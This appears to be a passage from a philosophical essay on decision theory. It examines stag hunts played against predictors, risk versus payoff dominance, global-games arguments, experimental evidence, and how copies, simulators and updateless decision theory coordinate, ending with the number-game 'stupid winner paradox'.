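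A small improvement can show whether two options are tied or merely both permitted. If they are tied, any improvement to one of them, however small, should make it the only rational choice. Add an amount x to both of stag's payoffs in the original stag hunt, and let the predictor be perfect. EDT treats the options as tied only when x is −1, and the risk-dominance rule only when x is 1. On the permissive view, both options are permissible whenever x is between −1 and 3, so an improvement of 0.1 doesn't require the agent to hunt stag. If she has settled on hare, she can be sure that the predictor forecast hare, and in that case stag would pay 0.1 while hare pays 3.

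Gallow tries to allow for theories like this. His proofs assume that a theory ranks every pair of options, but he suggests in a footnote that anyone who rejects this can read "at least as rational as" to mean "not less rational than". The suggestion fails when slightly improving one option doesn't make it more rational than the other. Ordinary stag is not less rational than hare, and hare is not less rational than slightly improved stag, but ordinary stag is less rational than improved stag. The relation is therefore not transitive under the new reading, and Gallow's definition of a stable theory requires transitivity.

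Philosophers often use small improvements to argue that some pairs of goods, such as two very different careers, are not equal even though neither is better. *Hard Choices Made Harder* discusses Ruth Chang's idea that such goods are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The payoffs in a stag hunt, by contrast, lie on a single scale, where 4 is more than 3. On the permissive view, the choices are hard to compare. Which option is better depends on the forecast, and the agent's best evidence about the forecast is the choice she is trying to make.

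### Spencer's pluralism and Fusco's predictors

Weatherson attributes the permissive verdict to Fusco and to a 2023 paper by Spencer. In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (2019), Spencer defends a different claim that is easy to confuse with that verdict. He thinks that the quantity that makes options rationally permissible, such as U or V, can vary from one decision problem to another.

Spencer rejects V because he takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He argues against U with a case involving a predictor called the Frustrater. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater expected her to take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The boxes always contain $100 in total, so whatever she believes, at least one has an expected payoff of $50 or more, and CDT rules out the envelope.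 Yet anyone who takes a box can expect to find it empty, and Spencer thinks the agent is rationally required to take the envelope.

Spencer explains both verdicts by asking which quantity can guide the agent. Ideally, she would choose the option that in fact has the highest payoff, but she usually doesn't know which one that is. She should therefore use the best quantity that she can act on. He scores each quantity by how much she can expect to get from options that maximise it, and argues that U scores highest among the quantities that depend only on her beliefs and desires. But U can guide her only if some option maximises it both on her present credences and on the supposition that she chooses that option. No option meets this condition in the Frustrater's problem, so she has to use a different quantity there.

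In the stag hunt, U can guide her. If she is 80% sure that she will hunt stag, stag maximises U now and would still maximise U if she chose it. At 70%, the same is true of hare. So Spencer's 2019 theory requires whichever option her present credences favour, and permits both only at the tipping credence. This makes it closer to Joyce's view than to the permissive one.

Spencer's theory also counts against the payoff-dominance rule. His Three Shells case works much like Schwarz's black and white boxes. Shell A contains $5 if the predictor expected the agent to choose it and nothing otherwise. If the predictor expected her to choose B or C, the shell it expected her to choose contains $9 and the other one of that pair contains $10. The rule selects A because only A is ratifiable. Wedgwood's and Gallow's theories also select A. But Spencer thinks choosing A is permissible only for an agent already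 confident that she will choose it.

Fusco reaches the permissive view while answering a dilemma that Ahmed and Adam Elga posed for CDT. The dilemma combines a bet on whether a set of deterministic laws is true with a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. Fusco replies by treating laws of nature as predictors, so that what an agent does is evidence about which laws hold, even though she can't change them. Fusco also emphasises decision dependence. In a stag hunt, choosing either option gives the agent beliefs that support that choice, which is a reason to permit both. Joyce also accepts the dependence, but uses the agent's starting credence to decide between the options.

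### Does the permissive view give any guidance?

A theory that sometimes permits either choice in a stag hunt may annoy someone who wants advice, but it still rules out some choices, such as hunting stag against a predictor who is right only six times in ten, or taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz treats ratifiability as a condition on permissible choice because, without it, a theory could allow an agent to take an option while knowing that another is sure to be better.

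On Spencer's account of guidance, a fact can be an agent's reason for choosing an option only if she can know it before she chooses and would still know it on the supposition that she chooses that option. An agent facing a reliable predictor knows that stag will be the better option if she chooses it, and choosing it doesn't undermine that knowledge. The same is true of hare. She therefore has a lasting reason to stand by either choice, but no reason to prefer one to the other.

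So she has to pick, and tossing a coin is a bad way to do it. If the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land and guesses at random, tossing it has an expected payoff of 2.5. Taking the hare would give her 3 whatever the forecast, so tossing the coin isn't ratifiable. She needs to pick in a way that the predictor can foresee, and a predictor as reliable as the example supposes could foresee most ordinary whims.

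Picking more than once can also cost her money. Suppose she has put her name down for stag and can change her entry for a fee of 0.1 each time, and the perfect predictor forecasts her final entry. She changes to hare, intending to stay with it, and then changes back. Both changes are to options that are ratifiable even after the fee, but she ends up with 3.8 instead of the 4 she would have received by leaving her entry alone. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Ahmed argues that anyone who refuses options that are sure to leave her worse off than some alternative should also refuse sequences of choices that are sure to do so.

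A defender could reply that the permission to pick ends once the agent has picked. After putting her name down for stag, she is confident that the predictor forecast stag, and on that evidence changing to hare would lose her money. This reply is sensible, but it lets her current credence decide the matter after the first pick. The defender then has to explain why her credence didn't matter before the pick, when she may already have been fairly sure of what she would do.

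The permissive view is hardest to accept when the payoffs are very unequal. Suppose the Nice Demon pays $1 for A and $1,000,000 for B, but only if it forecast the agent's choice correctly. The payoff-dominance and risk-dominance rules both select B. Orthodox CDT does too, unless the agent is more than 99.9999% sure that the forecast was A. On the permissive view, she may still choose A. A defender can reply that once she has settled on A, she can be sure that B would pay nothing, but few people would find this reassuring. If the defender instead lets the size of the payoffs rule out A, the view becomes another selection rule. Dividing B's payoffs by a million turns this case into the symmetric problem, so the new rule would violate even the weak Sure Thing Principle.

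## A stag hunt with uncertain payoffs: the argument for the safer option

On the permissive view, the agent just has to pick. Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory of games that would never leave players in that position. Van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* that they required a theory of rational play to recommend, in every game, a single combination of choices that no player would want to abandon, and to base the recommendation only on the game's mathematical structure. Two hunters who both accepted such a theory would know what to expect of each other. But the theory has to recommend one of the two options in a stag hunt, and Harsanyi later changed his mind about which one it should be.

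### From payoff dominance to risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority because they thought rational players can rely on collective rationality. If both hunters see that hunting stag together is better for both, each can trust the other to hunt stag.

Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing. He cites Robert Aumann's view that talking beforehand cannot create trust where there was none. For example, in a version of the game where hunting hare yields 3 if the other hunter goes for stag and 2 if not, a hunter who intends to hunt hare still wants the other to go for stag. He will therefore promise to hunt stag whatever he intends, so his promise is no evidence of what he will do.

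Collective rationality is an even weaker reason to hunt stag when the other party is a predictor. A predictor that gets 1 for any correct forecast does no better when the agent hunts stag than when it hunts hare, so the two have no shared interest in stag.

The case for risk dominance starts from what each player has reason to do individually. For games with two players, two options and two strict equilibria, Harsanyi and Selten derived the criterion from four axioms:

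- Either one equilibrium risk-dominates the other or neither does.
- Neither does if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria.
- Changes to the payoffs that leave every best reply the same make no difference.
- Making an equilibrium more attractive to one player, with all else equal, preserves its lead or breaks a tie in its favour.

These axioms are enough to settle the hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3. Subtracting 3 from both of a hunter's payoffs when the other chooses stag leaves best replies unchanged. After this is done for both hunters, each gets 1 if both choose stag, 3 if both choose hare and 0 otherwise. Suppose one hunter's payoff for joint hare is reduced from 3 to 1/3. Multiplying all of that hunter's payoffs by 3 then gives 3 for joint stag and 1 for joint hare, the mirror image of the other hunter's 1 and 3, so by the second axiom neither equilibrium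 risk-dominates the other. Raising the 1/3 back to 3 makes joint hare more attractive to that hunter, so hare risk-dominates stag.

The derivation depends mostly on the third axiom, which payoff dominance violates, as the bonus for hare forecasts showed. Someone who thinks the bonus should count will therefore reject the axiom, and the derivation gives them no reason to change their mind.

Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, reports that Harsanyi withdrew the 1988 position and came to regard the inferior equilibrium as the rational choice, but cites only a Wikipedia entry for this. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measurements to estimate the probability that each equilibrium will emerge, and selects the most probable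 one.

### Lowering the threshold

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derive risk dominance without such axioms. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from some range, and each player observes them with a small error. For games with two players and two options, they prove that as the error shrinks towards zero, players who repeatedly rule out dominated strategies must end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

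Weatherson works through an example in which hare pays an unknown amount x:

| | Other chooses stag | Other chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | x | x |

Any value of x from −1 to 5 is equally likely. Each hunter sees a signal within 0.25 of x, and the two errors are independent. Whatever the other hunter does, hare is better if x is above 4 and stag is better if x is below 0. If x is between 0 and 4, the game has two pure equilibria.

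A higher signal makes hare more attractive, so a hunter's strategy is to set a threshold and hunt stag if the signal is below it and hare if it is above. The argument rules out the highest thresholds first and then works down to lower ones.

1. A hunter whose signal is above 4.25 can be certain that x is above 4, so hare is better. This eliminates every threshold above 4.25.
2. Now take a hunter whose signal is 3.875. The best she can hope for is that the other hunter's threshold is 4.25. The chance that his signal is below 4.25 is then 96.875%, so stag has an expected payoff of 4 × 0.96875 = 3.875, exactly what she expects from hare. At any higher signal hare is better. This eliminates every threshold above 3.875.
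3. The other hunter can work this out too, so the best she can now hope for is a threshold of 3.875. Repeating the calculation with that figure eliminates every threshold above 3.599.

In general, if the other hunter's threshold is at most y, a hunter whose signal is lower than y by a small amount z gives at most a probability of 0.5 + 2z − 2z² to his choosing stag. Setting four times this probability equal to her own signal gives the next limit:

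| Round | Highest threshold left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.250 |
| 2 | 3.875 |
| 3 | 3.599 |
| 4 | 3.378 |
| 7 | 2.910 |
| 10 | 2.617 |

If both hunters use the same threshold and one receives a signal exactly at it, the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below hers, so she gives a probability of one half to his choosing stag. Stag is then worth 2 to her, and hare is worth whatever her signal indicates. As long as the threshold is above 2, she does better to choose hare, and the threshold falls again. The same reasoning from below raises low thresholds towards 2. Both hunters therefore choose stag when their signals are below 2 and hare when they are above it. Risk dominance also switches from stag to hare at 2, because hare's payoffs add up to 2x and stag's add up to 4.

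Each threshold above 2 is eliminated after a finite number of rounds, but no fixed number of rounds eliminates them all. A hunter whose signal is 3 must take the hare from the seventh round on.

This is surprising because she knows that x is at most 3.25 and that both hunters would do better by hunting stag. She also knows that the other hunter knows this. His signal is at most 3.5, so he knows that x is at most 3.75. But if his signal is 3.5, he thinks hers might be as high as 4, and then she couldn't rule out that x is 4.25. So she doesn't know that he knows that she knows that x is below 4, and this small gap in their knowledge of each other is enough for the argument to work.

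Weatherson points out that the size of the error doesn't matter, as long as there is some error. Van Damme adds that the result doesn't depend on the assumptions about how likely each payoff is or how the errors arise. In his version, hare yields x + 1 if the other hunter chooses stag and x if not. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability one half, the expected value of stag is 2 and that of hare is x + 1/2, so the threshold for x is 3/2.

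*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) extends the argument to games with more than two options and does not rely on dominant strategies. An equilibrium is the only one left if the probability that each player must assign to the others playing it is below the belief potential, which is a property of the players' information. In the hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, that probability is 1/4 for hare and 3/4 for stag.

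With many players and many options, the argument is less useful for deciding which equilibrium they should choose. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that exactly one combination of strategies survives as the errors vanish, but which one survives may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed. Weatherson (2018), in *Interests, Evidence and Games*, considers a similar objection to the two-player argument. He partly accepts it, but thinks the set-ups that lead to other equilibria are usually artificial, such as those where the signals have a systematic bias.

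### When only one player is uncertain

Weatherson needs the argument to address a puzzle about knowledge. He thinks a person's evidence can depend on what is at stake, and he wants a theory that determines when a proposition is part of that evidence. He imagines a game between Human and an idealised figure called the Radical Interpreter, who assigns evidence to Human to make Human's choice rational.

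Human can take or decline a bet on a proposition, winning 1 if it is true and losing 100 if it is false. Human's other evidence makes the proposition 90% probable. If the proposition is itself part of Human's evidence, the bet is sure to win and is worth 1. If it isn't, the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. Human's payoffs come first, and the Interpreter gets 1 when the assignment fits the choice:

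| | In Human's evidence | Not in Human's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the bet** | 1, 1 | −9.1, 0 |
| **Decline** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

This game has the same structure as the predicted stag hunt, and taking the bet corresponds to hunting the stag. Taking the bet is payoff-dominant, but declining is risk-dominant because its payoffs add up to 0, while those for taking the bet add up to −8.1. The tipping credence is 9.1/10.1, or about 0.9. Weatherson concludes that Human should decline, and that the proposition is therefore not part of Human's evidence. If Human stood to lose only 15, the bet would be worth −0.6 in the top-right cell, so taking it would be risk-dominant and the proposition would be part of Human's evidence.

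Van Damme and Carlsson assume that both players are uncertain about the payoffs. Human may well be uncertain, because people don't always know exactly what their evidence is, but an idealised Interpreter presumably isn't. Weatherson therefore proves that the argument needs only one player to have a noisy signal. Suppose that in the earlier hunt, where hunting hare yields x, one hunter sees x exactly while the other still sees it within 0.25.

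- The exact hunter takes the hare whenever x is above 4, so her threshold is at most 4.
- Suppose her threshold is at most y, where y is above 2. If the noisy hunter's signal is y or higher, there is at most an even chance that x is below y. Stag is worth at most 2 to him, so his threshold is also at most y.
- The exact hunter knows this. If x is slightly below y, the chance that his signal is below y is 1/2 + 2(y − x), which makes stag worth at most 2 + 8(y − x) to her. This exceeds x only if x is below (2 + 8y)/9, which becomes the new limit.

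The limit falls from 4 to 3.78, then to 3.58, and its distance from 2 shrinks by a ninth each round. After six rounds it is below 3. Weatherson's published formula has the distance shrink by a fifth because of an arithmetical slip, but the end point is the same.

### When everyone knows the payoffs

The original stag hunt has no noise, and both hunters know that hunting hare yields 3. In 2018, Weatherson treated this game as the limit of games with smaller and smaller errors, so that whatever is rational with tiny errors is also rational with none. He has since called this a mistake, and now holds that the argument fails when both players know the payoffs precisely and it is common knowledge that they are rational.

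He says little about why, beyond calling the limiting case special, but his account of the proof suggests a reason. Each round of deletion removes more strategies only because the signals have a margin of error. If both hunters know that x is 3, neither stag nor hare is dominated, so there is nothing to delete in the first round or any later one.

A defender might reply that it would be odd for rational play to change abruptly when an error of one part in a million disappears. But the change has a cause, because the hunters have common knowledge that x is below 4 only when the error is zero. Smaller errors also require much more reasoning. In the game with one noisy signal, bringing the limit below 3 takes six rounds if the error is up to 0.25, and 139 rounds if it is up to 0.01. People who can't follow 139 rounds of reasoning about each other have no reason to expect others to act on it.

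Experimenters usually tell all their subjects the payoffs, so laboratory experiments give some idea of what people do in the case that Weatherson now leaves open. In the first stag hunt experiment, published by Russell Cooper and co-authors in 1992, 30 subjects played 22 rounds with changing partners. On the scale of the example above, stag paid 5 or 0 and hare paid 4, so the tipping credence was 0.8. Without communication, the subjects overwhelmingly chose hare. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled these data with data from two later experiments with equivalent payoffs, and found that the share choosing stag fell from 41% in the first round to 13% in the eighth.

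Such results once suggested that risk dominance determined behaviour. But in the game with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, where the tipping credence is only slightly lower, more than half of the subjects in the pooled data were still choosing stag in the eighth round.

Dal Bó and colleagues then ran an experiment of their own in which 70 subjects played 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner in each round. Two hunters who both chose stag got 90 points each, and two who both chose hare got 60. The payoffs for failing to match varied, so that stag was risk-dominant in half of the games. Overall, 61% of choices were stag in the first round and 51% in the last. Two of the games show how poorly risk dominance can predict:

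| Lone stag hunter gets | Lone hare hunter gets | Risk-dominant option | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | stag | 40% |
| 40 | 85 | hare | 50% |

Groups playing the same game also differed widely. In one game where stag was risk-dominant, over 90% of subjects in one session ended up choosing it, while in another session the share fell below 20%.

Risk aversion does not seem to explain why subjects chose hare. In a parallel set of sessions, each point raised a subject's chance of winning a fixed $35, so even a cautious person should try to maximize expected points. By the last round, those subjects behaved no differently from the others. The number of games mattered more. Subjects who played a single stag hunt in each round chose stag considerably more often than those who played many, even in a game where hare was risk-dominant.

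People also respond to how much better the good equilibrium is. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, analyses 2,528 choices from ten experiments and describes two games that standard measures rate as equally risky, both with a tipping credence of about 0.54. The share choosing stag fell from 64% in the first round to 50% by the 75th in one game, but rose from 81% to 88% in the other, where the gap between the two equilibrium payoffs was larger. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a coordination game in which only half of the subjects chose the option that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

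Some economists read the evidence more favourably. In *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, Harrison counts a 2009 paper by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels as strong experimental support for the global-games approach. The stag hunts described here fit that approach less well, because different groups settled on different equilibria of the same game. Such differences would be expected if commonly known payoffs allow both equilibria and each group's early rounds determine which one it reaches.

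### What the predictor has to miss

The argument depends on a hunter at the threshold being unsure what the other will do. She gives a probability of one half to each of his choices because neither can see the other's signal. Below, a predictor replaces the other hunter, which extends the argument beyond the cases it was devised for.

The agent sees a signal within 0.25 of x, and stag gives her 4 if the predictor forecast stag and 0 if it forecast hare. Suppose that the predictor foresees what she does, including the effect of any error in her signal, and that she hunts stag only when her signal is below a threshold of 3.5. If her signal is just below 3.5, the predictor has forecast stag and she gets 4, whereas hare would have given her about 3.5. If her signal is just above 3.5, she takes the hare, the predictor has forecast hare, and stag would have given her nothing. She has no reason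 in either case to want a different threshold.

The same is true of every threshold from 0 to 4. With a threshold above 4, she would sometimes hunt stag when she expected more than 4 from hare, and with one below 0, she would sometimes take the hare when she expected a loss from it, although hunting stag could not result in a loss. Deletion still eliminates those thresholds, but no others. She will certainly take the hare at a signal of 4.1, and when she was playing with another hunter, this mattered at 3.9 because the other hunter might have seen 4.1. The predictor has no signal of its own, so what she would do at 4.1 doesn't affect its forecast at 3.9. Each signal therefore presents her with a separate stag hunt in which both options are ratifiable. She doesn't even need a threshold. She could hunt stag at signals between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, take the hare at all other signals above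 0, and still have no reason to change.

A predictor that sometimes makes mistakes narrows the range of possible thresholds. Let p be the probability that its forecast is right when her signal is at the threshold, whichever option she chooses. If she hunts stag at the threshold, stag is worth 4p, so the threshold can't be above 4p. If she takes the hare, stag would have been worth 4(1 − p), so the threshold can't be below 4(1 − p).

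| Accuracy at the threshold | Stable thresholds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 to 4 |
| 99% | 0.04 to 3.96 |
| 90% | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| 75% | 1 to 3 |
| 50% | 2 only |

The last row of the table gives Van Damme and Carlsson's result. Their argument selects the risk-dominant option when, at the one point where the agent is undecided, the other party's choice is no better a guide to hers than a coin toss.

A predictor can be very reliable overall and still do no better than chance when the agent's signal is right at her threshold. Suppose it knows x and the agent's threshold exactly, but cannot foresee the error in her signal. It forecasts stag whenever x is below her threshold. When her signal is right at the threshold, x is as likely to be above it as below, so the forecast is as likely to be hare as stag. Weatherson's proof with one noisy signal then applies again, with the agent as the noisy player.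 The highest threshold she can defend falls from 4 to 3.78, then to 3.58, and so on towards 2.

If she settles on 2, this predictor is wrong only when x and her signal fall on opposite sides of 2. Its forecasts are right about 98% of the time across all possible values of x, and about 99.9% of the time if her signals are accurate to within 0.01. To judge whether the argument for hare applies to her, the agent therefore needs to know whether the predictor can foresee her choice in borderline cases, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

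She may wonder why borderline cases should matter if her signal is 3, well below 3.5. If she plans to hunt stag up to 3.5, this predictor is certain to have forecast stag, and she will get 4. The plan fails only for signals close to 3.5. With a signal of 3.49, stag is worth just over 2 to her, so she would take the hare, and the predictor would foresee that her real threshold is lower. The same reasoning then applies to the lower threshold, and so on, until the threshold has dropped below 3 and the predictor no longer forecasts stag. If she could bind herself to a threshold in advance, and the predictor knew it, a threshold of 4 would give her the highest average payoff. This argument for hare therefore leaves her wishing she had been able to commit herself, as does the evidentialist's reason for paying to commit herself in the coins-and-signals game.

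None of this affects the risk-dominance rule, which still puts the threshold at 2 because stag's margin is 4 − x and hare's is x. But when the predictor foresees her actual choice, global games no longer provide independent support for the rule, so its defenders have to rely on Wedgwood's and Gallow's claim that margins are what matter.

The same question arises about Weatherson's Radical Interpreter, which tries to make Human's actual choice rational. If the Interpreter already knows what Human chooses, it resembles the predictor that foresees everything. Both equilibria then remain, and the bet doesn't determine what Human's evidence is. Weatherson's proof works only if the Interpreter has to assign the evidence without knowing how Human has misjudged the payoffs.

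## Copies and simulators: when the predictor is also a player

The predictors discussed so far gain only from being right, if they gain at all, so they have no stake in whether the agent hunts stag. But a predictor may also be a hunter with the same payoffs as the agent. The simplest example is an exact copy of her, made just before the hunt. Neither can see or influence the other, but because they reason identically, each can infer the other's choice from her own as reliably as from a perfect forecast.

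### Two copies hunting stag

EDT recommends stag. If the agent hunts stag, so does her copy, and she gets 4, whereas if she takes the hare, they both get 3. EDT still recommends stag if the copy is inexact, as long as it matches her choice more than three times in four. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) makes a similar point about programmers who can forecast an AI system's conduct with 90% accuracy.

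Douglas Hofstadter reached the same conclusion in 1983 without assuming copies. He argued that if reasoning dictates an answer, all ideal reasoners in the same situation will reach it. In a symmetric game they will therefore all make the same choice, so they need only ask which shared choice has the highest payoff. He called this superrationality. Fourny (2017) explains in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* that superrational players start by assuming that only one strategy is rational. Anyone who holds the permissive view will reject that assumption for the stag hunt, because on that view two perfectly rational hunters could choose differently. The argument is safer for exact copies than for rational strangers, because copies can't choose differently.

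Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), treats the agent's decision as the output of an algorithm. To evaluate stag, the agent supposes that the algorithm outputs stag wherever it runs, so she also supposes that her copy hunts stag. Functional decision theory, a later theory in the same tradition, uses the same kind of supposition.

Copies can still fail to hunt together under the first version of UDT if they see different things. Suppose one wakes in a red room and the other in a blue room. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* distinguishes UDT 1.0, which chooses the best response to what the agent has observed, from UDT 1.1, which chooses a policy covering every possible observation. Under UDT 1.0, the copy in the red room considers what would follow if the algorithm chose stag for red. This doesn't determine the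 choice for blue, so the copy might take the hare if it is less than 75% confident that the other will hunt stag. UDT 1.1 compares policies by their average payoff across the two rooms. Stag in both rooms yields 4, hare in both yields 3, and a different choice in each yields 1.5, so UDT 1.1 chooses stag in both.

Under CDT, the agent hunts stag only if her credence that the copy will do so is above the tipping credence of 3/4. Since the copy does whatever she does, this is also her credence that she will hunt stag herself, so whether the two end up hunting stag depends on the credence they both start with.

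Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT considers impossible situations in which identical algorithms give different outputs. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the copy cooperates with probability r, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 2r + 1, so copies who follow CDT always defect. The objection is less damaging in the stag hunt, where such copies can hunt stag together and have no reason to change.

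They can also arrange this in advance. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent who expects to be copied would modify itself beforehand to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a resolution is enough. If the agent resolves to hunt stag before it is copied, both copies will remember the resolution, and if each is confident that the other will keep it, CDT recommends keeping it too.

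### Equilibria for players who foresee each other

The test for a Nash equilibrium relies on the assumption that if one player had chosen differently, the other's choice would have stayed the same. Fourny rejects this assumption. In his theory, the players correctly foresee each other's choices, and would also have foreseen any other choice.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) develops this idea for games in which players take turns and can see all earlier moves. In one example, Peter can end the game with 0 for both players or let Mary decide. Mary can then choose 1 for each of them, or 2 for herself and −1 for Peter. Under ordinary backward reasoning, Mary would take the 2, so Peter ends the game. In a perfect prediction equilibrium, Mary reasons that if she were going to take the 2, Peter would have foreseen it and never let her decide, so she chooses 1 each.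 Both kinds of reasoning give the same result in a stag hunt with turns, because a second hunter who sees the first go after the stag does best to join in.

Fourny's counterpart for simultaneous moves is the perfectly transparent equilibrium. To find it, one repeatedly deletes any combination that gives a player less than that player could guarantee by choosing differently. In the stag hunt this takes two steps:

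1. Either hunter can guarantee 3 by taking the hare. A lone stag hunter gets 0, which eliminates both combinations in which only one of them hunts stag.
2. Joint stag and joint hare remain. Between these, choosing stag now guarantees 4, which eliminates joint hare.

Fourny assumes that players are never indifferent between two outcomes. A hare payoff that is always 3 violates this assumption, but the same steps work if the two hare payoffs differ slightly. He proves that there is at most one such equilibrium, that no other outcome would be better for everyone, and that the equilibrium matches Hofstadter's answer in symmetric games.

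A causal theorist will object to the second step, which requires each hunter to accept that if she had hunted stag, the other would have too, even though her choice has no influence on his. Fourny replies that two events can depend on each other in this way without either causing the other, and gives measurements of entangled particles as an example. But Fourny and colleagues describe one-boxers and two-boxers as equally rational people who start from different assumptions. So their work shows what follows if the players accept the conditional, but gives a two-boxer little reason to accept it.

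Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria are closer to EDT. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' joint choices. Each player evaluates an option by its expected payoff given that she chooses it, and every option with positive probability must be at least as good as the alternatives. For options with zero probability, Spohn uses the limit of distributions that give them small positive probabilities.

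In the stag hunt, let m be the probability that the other hunter chooses stag given that the agent does. Stag is then worth 4m and hare is worth 3.

- Joint stag is an equilibrium with m equal to 1.
- Joint hare is an equilibrium if m is at most 3/4, so that a hunter who did go for stag would still have a fair chance of being alone.
- If both options have positive probability, m must be exactly 3/4 for each hunter. For example, they might both hunt stag with probability 0.3, both take the hare with probability 0.5, and split up in either direction with probability 0.1 each.

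| Concept | If the agent chose differently, the other hunter | Equilibria in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | would choose the same as before | joint stag, joint hare, and one in which each independently chooses stag with probability 3/4 |
| Fourny | would have foreseen it and responded | joint stag |
| Spohn | would choose according to the conditional probabilities | all the Nash equilibria, plus a range of correlated ones |

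In this game, Spohn's definition allows more equilibria than Nash's, and Fourny's allows fewer. But if the hunters are known to be exact copies, m must be 1, and joint hare is no longer a dependency equilibrium.

### Battle of the sexes

These ways of reaching stag rely on both hunters preferring the same outcome. In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but she would rather go to the opera and he would rather go to the football. Her payoffs come first:

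| | He goes to the opera | He goes to the football |
|---|---|---|
| **She goes to the opera** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **She goes to the football** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both joint outings are Nash equilibria. Neither is payoff-dominant, because she does better in one and he does better in the other. Neither is risk-dominant, because the product of their losses from leaving is the same for both (3 × 1 and 1 × 3). Fourny's procedure eliminates every outcome. It first deletes the outcome where each goes to the other's favourite, then the one where each goes to their own. With only the joint outings left, she can guarantee 3 by choosing the opera, which eliminates the joint trip to the football, and he can guarantee 3 by choosing the football, which eliminates the joint trip to the opera.

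Reasoning alike doesn't help the couple either. If they think of their options as "my favourite" and "your favourite", the game is symmetric, and two superrational players will each choose their own favourite and get 1. Under UDT 1.1 they could do better by treating their roles as observations. Going to the opera in either role and going to the football in either role are both policies that average 2.5, so the couple only need to break the tie the same way.

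Now suppose he can predict her choice perfectly and goes wherever he expects her to go. She then gets 3 by going to the opera and 2 by going to the football. She should choose the opera under the payoff-dominance rule, and also under the risk-dominance rule, because the opera's payoffs add up to 4 and the football's add up to 2. He goes to the opera too and gets 2, though he could have got 3 if she had been the predictor.

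### The number game

A game with larger stakes shows more clearly how predicting well can be a disadvantage. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2010), described it in *Another attempt to explain UDT* and called it "the stupid winner paradox". In the version that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a human and an agent following UDT each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

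Every pair of numbers adding up to 10 is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would get less. The players rank these equilibria in opposite orders.

The UDT agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent, but has heard that it is a very good predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because a dollar is better than nothing. So she writes 9, and the agent writes 1. She has no reason to write 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, and so might not leave her the full amount.

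From the human's side this is a predicted stag hunt. Suppose she is choosing between 5 and 9, and the simulator always writes whatever is left over from the number it expects:

| | Simulator expects 5 and writes 5 | Simulator expects 9 and writes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human writes 5** | 5 | 5 |
| **Human writes 9** | 0 | 9 |

Writing 9 is the stag option, with a tipping credence of 5/9. Both options are ratifiable if the simulator is perfect. EDT and the payoff-dominance rule select 9, while CDT's advice depends on which number she thinks the simulator expects. Writing 9 can still be the better choice when the simulator is imperfect. If the simulator expects the right number with probability p, writing 9 has an expected payoff of 9p, which is more than 5 when p is above 5/9. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a smaller game with numbers from 0 to 3, where asking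 for 2 beats asking for 1 against any simulator that is right more than half the time.

The risk-dominance rule selects 5 over 9, because their rows add up to 10 and 9. But it also selects 9 over 4 (9 against 8) and 4 over 5 (8 against 5), so its pairwise choices form a cycle, and the rule can't pick one number from the full range. It applies only to a choice between two options, so anyone using it here would first have to explain why the other numbers can be ignored.

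Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse. Its predictions are accurate, and 1 is the best reply to what the human wrote. It does worse because the human could foresee this reply, which made asking for 9 much less risky than it would have been if neither player could predict the other.

### Who commits first

The players write at the same time, so neither literally moves first. In a discussion following *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, one commenter compares the human's choice to a binding commitment, since a choice that the simulator can foresee limits what the simulator can expect to get. Another objects that she has only made a move in the game. Both descriptions predict the same result as if she had shown the simulator her number and left the room. The comparison explains why her ignorance is an advantage. She can't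 adjust her number to the simulator's, so only the simulator can adjust.

When cousin_it first presented the paradox, Vladimir Nesov replied that it wasn't surprising, because the problem just stipulates that the weaker player is a rock with "$9" written on it. The simulator can't bargain with a rock, so taking the remaining $1 is sensible, even though another opponent would have let it have more.

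Dai replied 13 years later that the human, unlike a rock, asks for 9 because she has worked out that her opponent will simulate her and then give its best reply. If she had expected it to write 5 regardless, she would have written 5. Her number therefore depends on how the simulator decides, though not on which number it actually writes. If Dai is right, the simulator could have got more by being a different kind of player. In 2023 he still considered the problem open.

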